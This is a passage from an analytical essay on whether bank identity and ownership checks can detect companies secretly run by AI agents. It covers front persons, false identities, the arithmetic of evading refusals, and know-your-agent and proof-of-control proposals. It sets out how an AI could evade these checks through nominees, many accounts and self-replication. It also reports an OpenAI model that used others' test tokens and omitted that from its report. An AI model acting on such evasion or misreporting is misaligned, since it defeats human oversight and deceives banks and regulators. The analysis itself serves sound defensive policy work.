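Comparing a selfie with an identity document is a relevant check on a false identity, because it tests whether the claimed person exists and is present. The evidence on whether an AI could defeat that check is thin and dated. In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on tasks an AI would need to do to copy itself, and found that they struggled to pass KYC checks. The AI Security Institute reported that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and that two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. That average covers several kinds of task, so it is not a pass rate for identity checks, and the institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Later models are much more capable. LoPucki argued that false identities are never safe from discovery, because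 the human they claim either does not exist or exists and could object. He added that business partners expect to meet the same human over time, though synthetic voices and video have weakened that point since 2018.

### No human at all

A company that admits to having no human owner or manager cannot name a controller, so a bank that follows the rules will turn it away. This conclusion rests on the text of the rules, which is strong evidence of what a bank should do but weaker evidence of what it does, since many banks in the email experiment did not ask for the owner's identity.

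The check is a weaker barrier than it seems, because an AI that faces it can look for a person to name, which would make its company one of the other three cases. The check also happens only when an account is opened, so it would miss a company whose owner died later while her AI agent kept running it. An unanswered letter, a payment that needs her approval or an unsigned tax form might then reveal her absence.

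| Case | Check most likely to catch it | Does the check test the relevant fact? | Evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed front person | Questions about the business; a search for repeated names | Only indirectly | Moderate on repeated names, weak on a single signature | Rarely caught on a first account |
| Unknowing signatory | Asking who makes the decisions | Yes, if the bank asks | Weak, mostly from professionals in human schemes | Sometimes caught, mainly by staff who call |
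| False or stolen identity | Document and live selfie | Yes | Moderate but dated, from simplified tests | Often caught where a provider requires a live face |
| No human from the start | Naming a controller | Yes | Strong on the rules, weaker on practice | Nearly always caught by a compliant bank |
| Human lost after opening | Approvals, letters, later reviews | Only by chance | Almost none | Could last for years |

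These ratings describe one application to one provider. An AI can apply many times, providers have to find it among many honest firms, and any account it obtains may later be closed. Three illustrations show how much each of these matters. Their inputs are assumptions chosen to be easy to follow, not estimates of real rates.

### Illustration 1: many providers

Let each provider refuse the company with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ providers accepts is

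$$1 - p^n.$$

If $p = 0.9$ and the company tries 20 providers, its chance of getting an account with at least one of them is 88 percent. At $p = 0.99$ it is 18 percent. Raising every provider's refusal rate from 90 to 99 percent therefore cuts each provider's mistakes by nine tenths, but cuts the company's chance of getting an account by only about four fifths.

In the first round of the email experiment, providers refused foreign enquirers about 90 percent of the time, if silence counts as a refusal. The rate is probably much lower for a company that looks ordinary and applies in its home country. If providers refused such a company half the time, it would have an 88 percent chance of being accepted at least once in three applications.

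LoPucki uses similar arithmetic for laws. He imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 percent chance of banning companies run by algorithms, and writes that an algorithm with a copy in each would on average survive in one. But the chance that at least one copy survives is 65 percent, because all ten jurisdictions would adopt the ban about a third of the time.

Refusals are more effective if providers share them. Let $s$ be the probability that a refusal reaches all the other providers and makes them refuse too. The company then succeeds on its third attempt, for example, only if two providers refused it, neither refusal spread, and the third accepted. Adding up the chances for every attempt gives

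$$(1-p)\,\frac{1-[p(1-s)]^n}{1-p(1-s)}.$$

| Chance that a refusal spreads ($s$) | Accepted somewhere, $p = 0.9$ | Accepted somewhere, $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 2% |

Even a small chance of a refusal spreading lowers the company's prospects a lot, because the company faces that chance after every refusal. With $p = 0.9$, a one in ten chance of spreading per refusal lowers them about as much as raising every provider's refusal rate from 90 to 96 percent would.

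In the Danish case, staff rejected all 60 filings because they suspected the person, not the individual filings. If they had judged each filing afresh, with a 90 percent chance of rejecting it, the chance of at least one getting through would have been 99.8 percent.

Mastercard's list of terminated merchants does not record simple refusals, and any shared list of names does little against a company that returns with a new signatory. In Denmark, however, some of the same signatories return with different companies. Erhvervsministeriet's *Kontrol fanger kriminelle i fordøren* (2024) attributes part of the rise in the ministry's straw-man checks to rejected straw men who reappear in other and newly formed companies. This suggests that willing people are scarce enough for organisers to reuse someone who has been rejected, though it may only mean that the organisers lose nothing by trying again.

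Banks' decisions are also far from independent, because providers buy the same verification software, search the same registers and exclude many of the same trades. A company that fails at one is more likely to fail at the next, which makes the checks more effective against applications with an obvious flaw. But a company that looks ordinary to one provider will look ordinary to most of them, so it doesn't need 20 attempts.

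### Illustration 2: rare targets

The false alerts that weaken account monitoring are also a problem at opening. Imagine that 1,000,000 companies apply for accounts in a year and that an AI controls 100 of them. A test catches 80 percent of the AI-controlled companies and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest:

$$0.8 \times 100 = 80, \qquad 0.02 \times 999{,}900 \approx 20{,}000.$$

The test flags about 20,000 companies, of which 80, or about one in 250, are AI-controlled. For half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only one in 12,500 honest companies. No known check on control has a false-flag rate close to that low.

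Whether this makes the test useless depends on what the bank does with the firms it flags. If the bank refuses them all, it turns away about 250 honest firms for each AI-controlled one. If it instead makes a 20-minute phone call to each, the calls take about 6,700 hours. FinCEN assumed in 2024 that identifying a company's owners takes 80 minutes per account, or 1.3 million hours for the same million applicants, so the calls would add about half a percent to that time.

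Suppose the callers catch 80 percent of the AI-controlled companies that the test flagged and wrongly fail 10 percent of the honest firms it flagged. They would then fail 64 AI-controlled companies and 2,000 honest firms, or about 31 honest firms for each AI-controlled one. Refusing all of them would do considerable harm, so the bank would need something better than the callers' impressions, such as evidence that the owner can stop the agents.

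Two of these assumptions are generous. The first is that the call and the test make mistakes independently. A front person who prepared well enough to pass the test would probably do well on the telephone too, so the callers would catch fewer than 80 percent of those who passed. The second is that the 2 percent error rate is the same for all kinds of honest companies. The test might be ten times as likely to flag an honest founder who lets her AI agents do nearly everything as it is to flag a plumber.

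The illustration also assumes that the bank looks at every applicant in the same way, whereas the Danish staff focused on one suspect. The share of bad filings among those in that person's name was very high, so it was practical to examine them all. A bank can similarly raise the share of bad companies among those it examines by starting with signatories who appear at several companies, although that again misses the person who signs for only one.

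### Illustration 3: upkeep

A company that loses its account has to get another one, so an AI that wants to hold many accounts faces a continuing cost. Let $A$ be the number of applications it makes a month, $r$ the share that providers accept and $d$ the share of its open accounts that providers close each month. The number of accounts settles where openings equal closures:

$$N = \frac{A\,r}{d}.$$

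With 20 applications a month, the result is as follows.

| | 5% of accounts close each month | 20% of accounts close each month |
|---|---|---|
| Providers accept 10% | 40 accounts | 10 accounts |
| Providers accept 1% | 4 accounts | 1 account |

Halving the acceptance rate has the same effect on $N$ as doubling the closure rate. A bank that cannot improve its checks at opening can therefore get the same result by reviewing accounts later. This may be easier, because by then the bank can examine the company's payments and ask the owner about them, who should remember them.

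Account closures would limit the number of AI-controlled companies with bank accounts in practice only if banks closed those companies' accounts at far above the ordinary rate. The eight British banks that reported to the Treasury Committee closed about 2.7 percent of their small-business accounts in a year. At that rate an account lasts 37 years on average, and the number of AI-controlled companies with accounts would take decades to level off. Banks may have no reason to close the account of an AI-controlled company that pays its bills.

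The formula also assumes that the number of applications is fixed. If each company earns enough to launch new ones, applications grow with accounts. With $a$ applications per existing account each month, the total grows whenever

$$a\,r > d,$$

which is Qu and colleagues' race between copying and takedown, applied to bank accounts. If each company makes one application every two months and providers accept 10 percent, the total grows as long as fewer than 5 percent of accounts close each month. Forming the companies is unlikely to slow this down. LoPucki found that some jurisdictions would register one within an hour and that fees started at about $70, though not in the same place. People could slow it down, since each application needs somebody's name.

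### One person or many

LoPucki built on Shawn Bayern's argument for companies run by algorithms, but the two disagree about how much the need for people limits an AI. Bayern thought that memberless companies added little risk because an algorithm could already do nearly as much through "a single willing collaborator". LoPucki replied that human collaborators are a burden. To control many companies, an AI must either recruit more people or put the same person in charge of all of them. Recruiting takes time, each person needs the right motive, and people are hard to assess in advance. Using one person gives a court a reason to treat the companies as one. A nominee might also ignore instructions, or discover that they come from an AI and tell somebody.

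The optimistic case for the checks rests on that last possibility, because a named human can answer questions, face charges or change sides. Finnish law prohibits straw-man arrangements, with rules that typically cover owners, board members and others in charge of a company, and the Finnish Tax Administration's *Don't agree to be a straw man* warns of serious consequences for taking part. The bank's records also remain useful after the checks fail. FATF and the Egmont Group report that information held by financial institutions was invaluable in many of the investigations they studied.

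Each new signatory adds a chance of exposure. If every signatory has a 5 percent chance of talking to the authorities in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is 5 percent with one signatory, 40 percent with ten and 64 percent with 20. But the average number of companies lost stays the same. An AI with 20 companies and a single signatory would lose all 20 if she talked, an average loss of one company a year. With a different signatory for each company, it would also lose one a year on average, usually without losing the rest. Recruiting more people therefore increases the AI's average losses only if the first one to talk leads investigators to the others. That might happen if the companies share a supplier, an address or a style of message, and somebody looks for the connection. Even a single discovery would reveal that an AI was recruiting front persons, and banks could start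 asking different questions.

One reason for pessimism is that nominees are cheap. If people lend their names for $90, and *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) could study the marketing of nominee services by mystery shopping, an AI with a modest income can probably find somebody. LoPucki describes nominees whom others can replace at will as notoriously pliable. The law may not deter them much either. *‘Front’ or ‘Straw Men’ Directors* (Engsig Sørensen, 2021) argued that the EU had made much progress against the abuse of companies but had done little about straw-man directors. Most importantly, the AI may need only one account to do harm. The difficulty of maintaining 40 accounts would then be irrelevant, and the checks would have to detect one person who signs once, which is where the evidence for detection is weakest.

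Prosecuting the signatory also does nothing to the AI itself. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a summary by three academics of their proposal for a new kind of company, calls the link from an AI's actions to a human "thin identity". It compares holding only that human responsible with pursuing Walmart's shareholders for what a rogue employee did. The academics argue that any agent needs resources to pursue its goals, so the law can influence it by taking them away. On that reasoning, a bank can affect the AI by freezing its account, even if the signatory never knew whom he was serving. The freeze works less well if the AI has accounts elsewhere.

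Taking away an account also matters only to an AI that uses one. LoPucki thought in 2018 that, without a company, an algorithm could collect a ransom in bitcoin but could not lease property, make contracts with legitimate businesses, open a bank account or have goods delivered from an online shop. Banks could therefore refuse every application without affecting an AI that needs only rented servers. An AI that needs a warehouse and a payroll still has to find a person to sign, and Neil would have to keep signing every year.

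## Which changes would make the checks test control as well as identity?

The American form requires Neil Garrity's name and title, and he can give both truthfully. A bank could add a question about who makes the company's decisions and whether that person can overrule the software. This would cost almost nothing. An unknowing signatory would probably name the founder, and Neil would have to admit his arrangement or lie in writing. An informed front person would lie, so most proposals rely on evidence other than the applicant's word.

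### Know your agent

Under know-your-agent (KYA) proposals, a bank checks the software as well as the customer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) divides the check into five dimensions. The right-hand column shows what Neil could file for Pruitt Scheduling.

| Dimension | What the bank would ask | Neil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | Pruitt Scheduling LLC |
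| Capability | What can it do, and with which model and tools? | The model's name, a list of tools, test results |
| Authority | What may it do, with which accounts and limits? | Run the company, up to a monthly limit |
| Provenance | What links each action to an instruction, a data source and a tool call? | Logs, and instructions that Joan wrote before she sold the company |
| Recourse | Who can pause it, revoke its authority or put a mistake right? | Neil |

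The answers can all be true without showing that the responsible person has stopped making decisions. Gong assumes that a human or an institution stays legally responsible for the agent, so the framework has no entry for this case.

Provenance logs come closest to testing control, because a careful reader would notice that no human had changed the agent's instructions since the sale. But an honest founder might also leave her agent's goals alone for a year because business is good. *SoK* sorts financial agents into four levels of autonomy, and at the highest level humans set the goals and constraints but do not approve individual transactions. The logs may also be incomplete, because they come from the agent or the software around it. The OpenAI model that paid with somebody else's test tokens left that step out of its report.

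An AI that hides its role has no reason to register. It can send its decisions to Neil, who logs in and makes the payments himself, so the bank deals only with a person.

Registration could still help indirectly, by removing honest firms from the pool a bank has to search. Suppose 200,000 of a bank's company accounts show signs of an agent at work, and an AI controls ten of those. If 95 percent of the honest firms register, about 10,000 unregistered ones remain, and one in 1,000 of them is AI-controlled instead of one in 20,000. That is still a poor rate, and it assumes that the ten stay unregistered. If Neil registers the agent and names himself as the person answerable for it, his company joins the group the bank worries about least.

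A register can also fill up with uninformative entries. Gong cites two studies of ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. One found that many of the registered agents were placeholders, and the other found evidence of real use mostly in a small subset. A bank's own register should have fewer such entries, since the bank can reject incomplete ones. But customers would then have to supply the missing details, and a founder who rents an off-the-shelf agent may not know which model it currently runs on. Her provider could supply most of the details, but the bank would then have to trust the provider as well as her.

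### Credentials for agents and for humans

A KYA record is little use unless the bank can tell which agent it is dealing with. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an agent's behaviour does not identify it, because the same prompt can lead it to act differently each time. Engineers therefore issue agents with digital credentials, which other parties can verify much as a browser verifies a website. One kind links the agent to the person or company that owns it, so that its actions can be traced to someone accountable.

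The A-corp, the new legal entity proposed in *How to Count AIs*, would use such credentials. Today a bank considering a loan to an LLC contacts the LLC's managers to confirm their authority. An agent acting for an A-corp would instead sign with a private cryptographic key, and checking the signature should take 100 to 300 milliseconds.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes KYAPay, a protocol that puts verified identity and payment details into a single token, which an agent can use to sign up with a new service and pay it in one step. This might have spared Joan from proving who she was to three providers. But a bank can also learn something about control from a slower check. A bank employee who calls a company's manager to confirm her authority may find that she knows nothing about the company. A signature shows only that whoever holds the key has used it. And if a front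 person passes the original check, her token carries that result to every provider that accepts it.

Proof-of-human credentials instead test whether a living person is there at all. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) presented them as a way to tell who is real online without giving up privacy. The idea grew out of blockchains, where one participant can pose as thousands. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such credentials, outlines a process in which an issuer examines evidence that the applicant is a person and gives her a credential. She can then use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that she holds one. This is a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else.

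Schemes differ in the evidence they accept. Idena, a blockchain project, gives participants a Turing test, which becomes weaker evidence as AI improves. Humanode scans faces, and other schemes, including World's, scan irises. In March 2026, World and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched AgentKit, an identity layer for what The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls "human-backed agents".

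These credentials would work against an invented person, and against a stolen identity unless the victim took part. They would not affect Neil, an informed front person or an unknowing signatory, because all of them are real people. Banks have less use for the credentials than social networks do, because a bank must know its customer's name and a live selfie already ties that name to a face. Iris scans also carry a high privacy risk, since people cannot replace their irises if the scans leak. In 2024 the data protection authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World's project, then called Worldcoin, to stop collecting scans there.

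### What regulators and banks have done

Singapore has gone furthest. In July 2026 its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published SAFR, a framework that puts a checkpoint between each decision an AI agent makes and its execution. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

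On 19 November the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, announced that MAS would develop a common KYA protocol. He said that a bank does not currently know whether an agent is acting with the customer's "full authorisation and control", according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. Through the protocol, the bank would learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, and how reliable it is. The bank could then set terms and open a separate channel for it. MAS also plans a trial in which agents manage company cash. Companies will set the mandates, and banks will decide the terms on which they accept each instruction, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

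Chia is right to ask about control, but the protocol would only identify whom the agent represents. For Pruitt Scheduling's agent, that is Pruitt Scheduling, which doesn't show who controls the company.

Britain is at an earlier stage. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published in July, recommends KYA protocols, rules on who is liable when an agent transacts, and common technical standards for authentication. Industry would lead the work at first, with legislation where necessary. The UK government (2026) accepted the recommendations addressed to it. On the same day, the Treasury opened a consultation on payment regulation that, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes payments by agents as a "major opportunity" for the country. The FCA published a review by one of its directors, Sheldon Mills, who expects customers to delegate more of their finances to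 agents. According to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), he told the *Financial Times* that the FCA needs greater powers to keep up.

The US standards agency NIST has begun work on identity and authorisation for agents, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). Banks have moved faster than their regulators. In one week of October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they do not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or move money from them. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) adds that Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's own risk. One motive was security, and another was the fear that agents would move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest, which would cost banks $47 billion a year by one estimate.

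Two of these banks have new terms covering agents. From January 2027 JPMorgan will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Wells Fargo already treats any payment by an agent as authorised by the customer, and it disclaims any duty to monitor agents. Such terms make sense for deciding who bears a loss. But under these contracts the customer counts as in control whatever the agent does, whereas a control check would investigate who is actually in control.

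These measures mostly concern agents that act for a bank's existing customers. Neither FATF nor the EU appears to have told banks how to treat an agent that applies for a company account, or a company whose owner no longer makes its decisions.

### Asking the owner to show control

Ravi Menon, who used to run MAS, said in November that banks should bind AI agents as tightly as any power of attorney, according to The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026). An ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who granted it revokes it or dies, but an AI agent's access to a bank account has no such limits unless the bank builds them in.

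A bank could test whether the owner has the equivalent power by asking her, in a live session, to revoke the agent's key and then make a small payment with her own login. Both actions happen on the bank's systems, so the bank could confirm for itself that she can stop the agent's payments from the account. It would be harder for her to show that she can switch off the agent itself, which may run on a server the bank cannot see. She could pause it from a control panel during the session, but a brief pause is weak evidence that the agent would stay off.

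Neil would pass this test because he has the president's login and could revoke the agent's key tomorrow. Passing shows that he can take control, but not that he ever does. The test is still useful because the police or a court would then have a named person who can stop the payments.

The test would also make it riskier for an AI to use a front person. The AI would presumably prefer her to have no access to the money, since she might take it. To pass, she would need a working login and enough knowledge to use it, so the AI would have to rely on her honesty as well as her silence. A signatory who didn't know that an AI agent ran the company might find out during the session. An AI using a false identity would have to produce a convincing person live.

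Some banks may make human approval a permanent condition. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, said in October that the bank was working with AI providers so that a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. But if every payment needs approval, owners will soon approve without reading, as Neil does. Gong suggests requiring approval in proportion to risk. An agent could buy data from an approved supplier by itself, but a new counterparty, an unusual amount or a change in the agent's permissions would need a person's approval.

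An interview could test whether the owner knows the reasons for recent decisions, as in the telephone call described earlier. The interviewer could pick three payments from the account and ask why the company made them. The account has no payments at the first application, so the interview should take place a few months later. It would have to be by video or in a branch, since IBTimes UK, citing Axios, reports that some agents have contacted bank call centres.

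There seems to be no published trial of such interviews, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit 200 real owners and 200 stand-ins briefed by those owners, then ask bank staff to tell them apart without revealing how many of each there were. With 200 stand-ins, the trial would measure the share that staff catch to within about seven percentage points. The result for the real owners would matter as much, since some may fail too. A fair procedure would let those owners prove control in another way, such as the demonstration with the agent's key.

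### Checks that expire

All these tests cover only one moment. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents, notes that an agent's credentials stay the same while the agent keeps changing, and it adds small test tasks to check whether the agent is working properly. Those tasks don't show who directs the agent, but a bank could apply the same idea to the owner by letting the agent's access lapse unless she renews it with a live identity check.

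Suppose access lasts $T$ days. If the owner dies or drifts away at a random point in that period, the agent keeps its access for at most $T$ days afterwards, and on average for

$$\frac{T}{2}.$$

If renewal were required every 90 days, a company whose human disappeared after the account opened would lose its ability to pay within 90 days, and typically after about 45. Without renewal, it could keep paying for years. No other proposal here directly addresses this case. Renewal does less about a willing front person, who can renew every quarter, though each renewal gives her another chance to refuse.

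At Arvanaghi's estimate of five minutes per identity check, renewal would take an owner 20 minutes a year. If all 5.3 million small-business accounts at the eight British banks required it, owners would spend about 1.8 million hours a year on renewals, but a bank needs them only for accounts that an agent can operate. Renewal would be a bigger problem for a founder who is in hospital when her access lapses. A grace period in which the agent can still pay wages and existing suppliers would protect her, but it would also give an ownerless company a few more weeks.

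A bank could also renew the identity check after certain events. Meow's customers can let an agent pay without approval, and good times to ask an owner to prove who she is again are when she chooses this option, when a signatory changes, and when a new key is issued. Banks already see all three of these events.

### Sharing what banks learn

A front person who fails an interview can apply to another bank the next day. As the earlier calculation showed, even a small chance that one refusal leads to others would cut a company's prospects sharply. The law already allows banks to share some information. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, provided they have notified FinCEN. Taking part is voluntary. A doubt about whether Neil decides anything is not obviously a suspicion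 of money laundering, so the protection may not cover it.

Singapore's COSMIC platform is closer to what this would need. MAS and six large banks launched it in April 2024 so that the banks could share information about customers who show signs of financial crime. The misuse of companies is one of the three risks it covers. In Britain, members of the fraud-prevention body Cifas record cases in a shared database, and an entry can make it hard for someone to open an account for years.

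That shows the danger of banks sharing refusals without reasons. In the earlier illustration, staff failed about 31 honest firms for every AI-controlled one, and every other bank could then turn those 31 founders away too. The EU's new regulation is meant to prevent this. From July 2027, banks can form partnerships to share information, but a bank must make its own assessment before using that information to decide against a customer. It would also help if banks shared facts instead of verdicts. If a bank reported that "the president could not explain three payments", the next bank could ask about those payments and Neil could respond.

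Privacy is another limit on information sharing between banks. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority objected to a bill that would have let banks jointly monitor customers' payments, and warned of mass surveillance. Exchanging a few facts about one applicant is far less intrusive than pooling all customers' transactions, but the people concerned may never learn what one bank has told another.

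Verified registers could do part of this work with less secrecy. Companies House gives each person who passes its identity check a personal code for all their appointments, so it can reliably link one signatory's companies even if her name is common. The Danish register caught its suspected straw man by finding the same person at more than one company. America has no register of domestic owners that could do the same.

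Banks also look for applications that come from the same device. This is likely to become less useful as AI agents fill in more of the applications, because hundreds of honest founders using one agent service may all appear to apply from the same data centre. A shared owner, address or supplier is better evidence that companies are linked.

### Privacy, honest firms and cost

| Change | Real person who signs, knowingly or not | False identity | Human lost after opening | Main cost |
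|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about who decides | Helps with the unknowing; gives the knowing a lie to tell | Little | None | Almost none |
| Know your agent | Little | Little | Some, if anyone reads the logs | Paperwork for firms that use agents |
| Proof-of-human credential | None | Strong | None without renewal | Biometric data |
| Demonstration of control | Some | Strong if live | None without renewal | Staff and owner time |
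| Interview about decisions | Some, but untested | Strong if live | Strong if repeated | Staff time, honest people who fail |
| Access that expires | Some | Some | Strong | Owners locked out by accident |
| Shared facts and registers | Strong only for repeat signatories | Some, if details recur | None | Privacy, errors that spread |

A company that admits to having no human fails the existing check, so it needs no column.

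The cost of staff time is easy to overestimate. FinCEN's 2024 figures imply about 5.7 million company accounts a year and about $49 for an hour of a bank's work. A 20-minute interview for each account would take 1.9 million hours and cost about $93 million, or $16 per account. That is a quarter of FinCEN's estimate of what banks were already spending on checking owners. It excludes the time spent on people who fail, whose cases need a second review, a manager's decision and perhaps a letter that would hold up if they complained. An account that earns the bank $300 a year can cover the cost of at most one such review.

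If the full set of tests applied to every company that uses an agent, some banks would find it cheaper to refuse all such companies. The founder in Nairobi who directs her agents every day could easily demonstrate control, which would give her the evidence of a real owner that she can't provide through an office or staff, but only if the bank offered her the test before turning her away. Regulators could reduce the risk of refusal by accepting a successful demonstration as a documented reason to keep a customer. None of the proposals in Singapore, Britain or the United States appears to include this.
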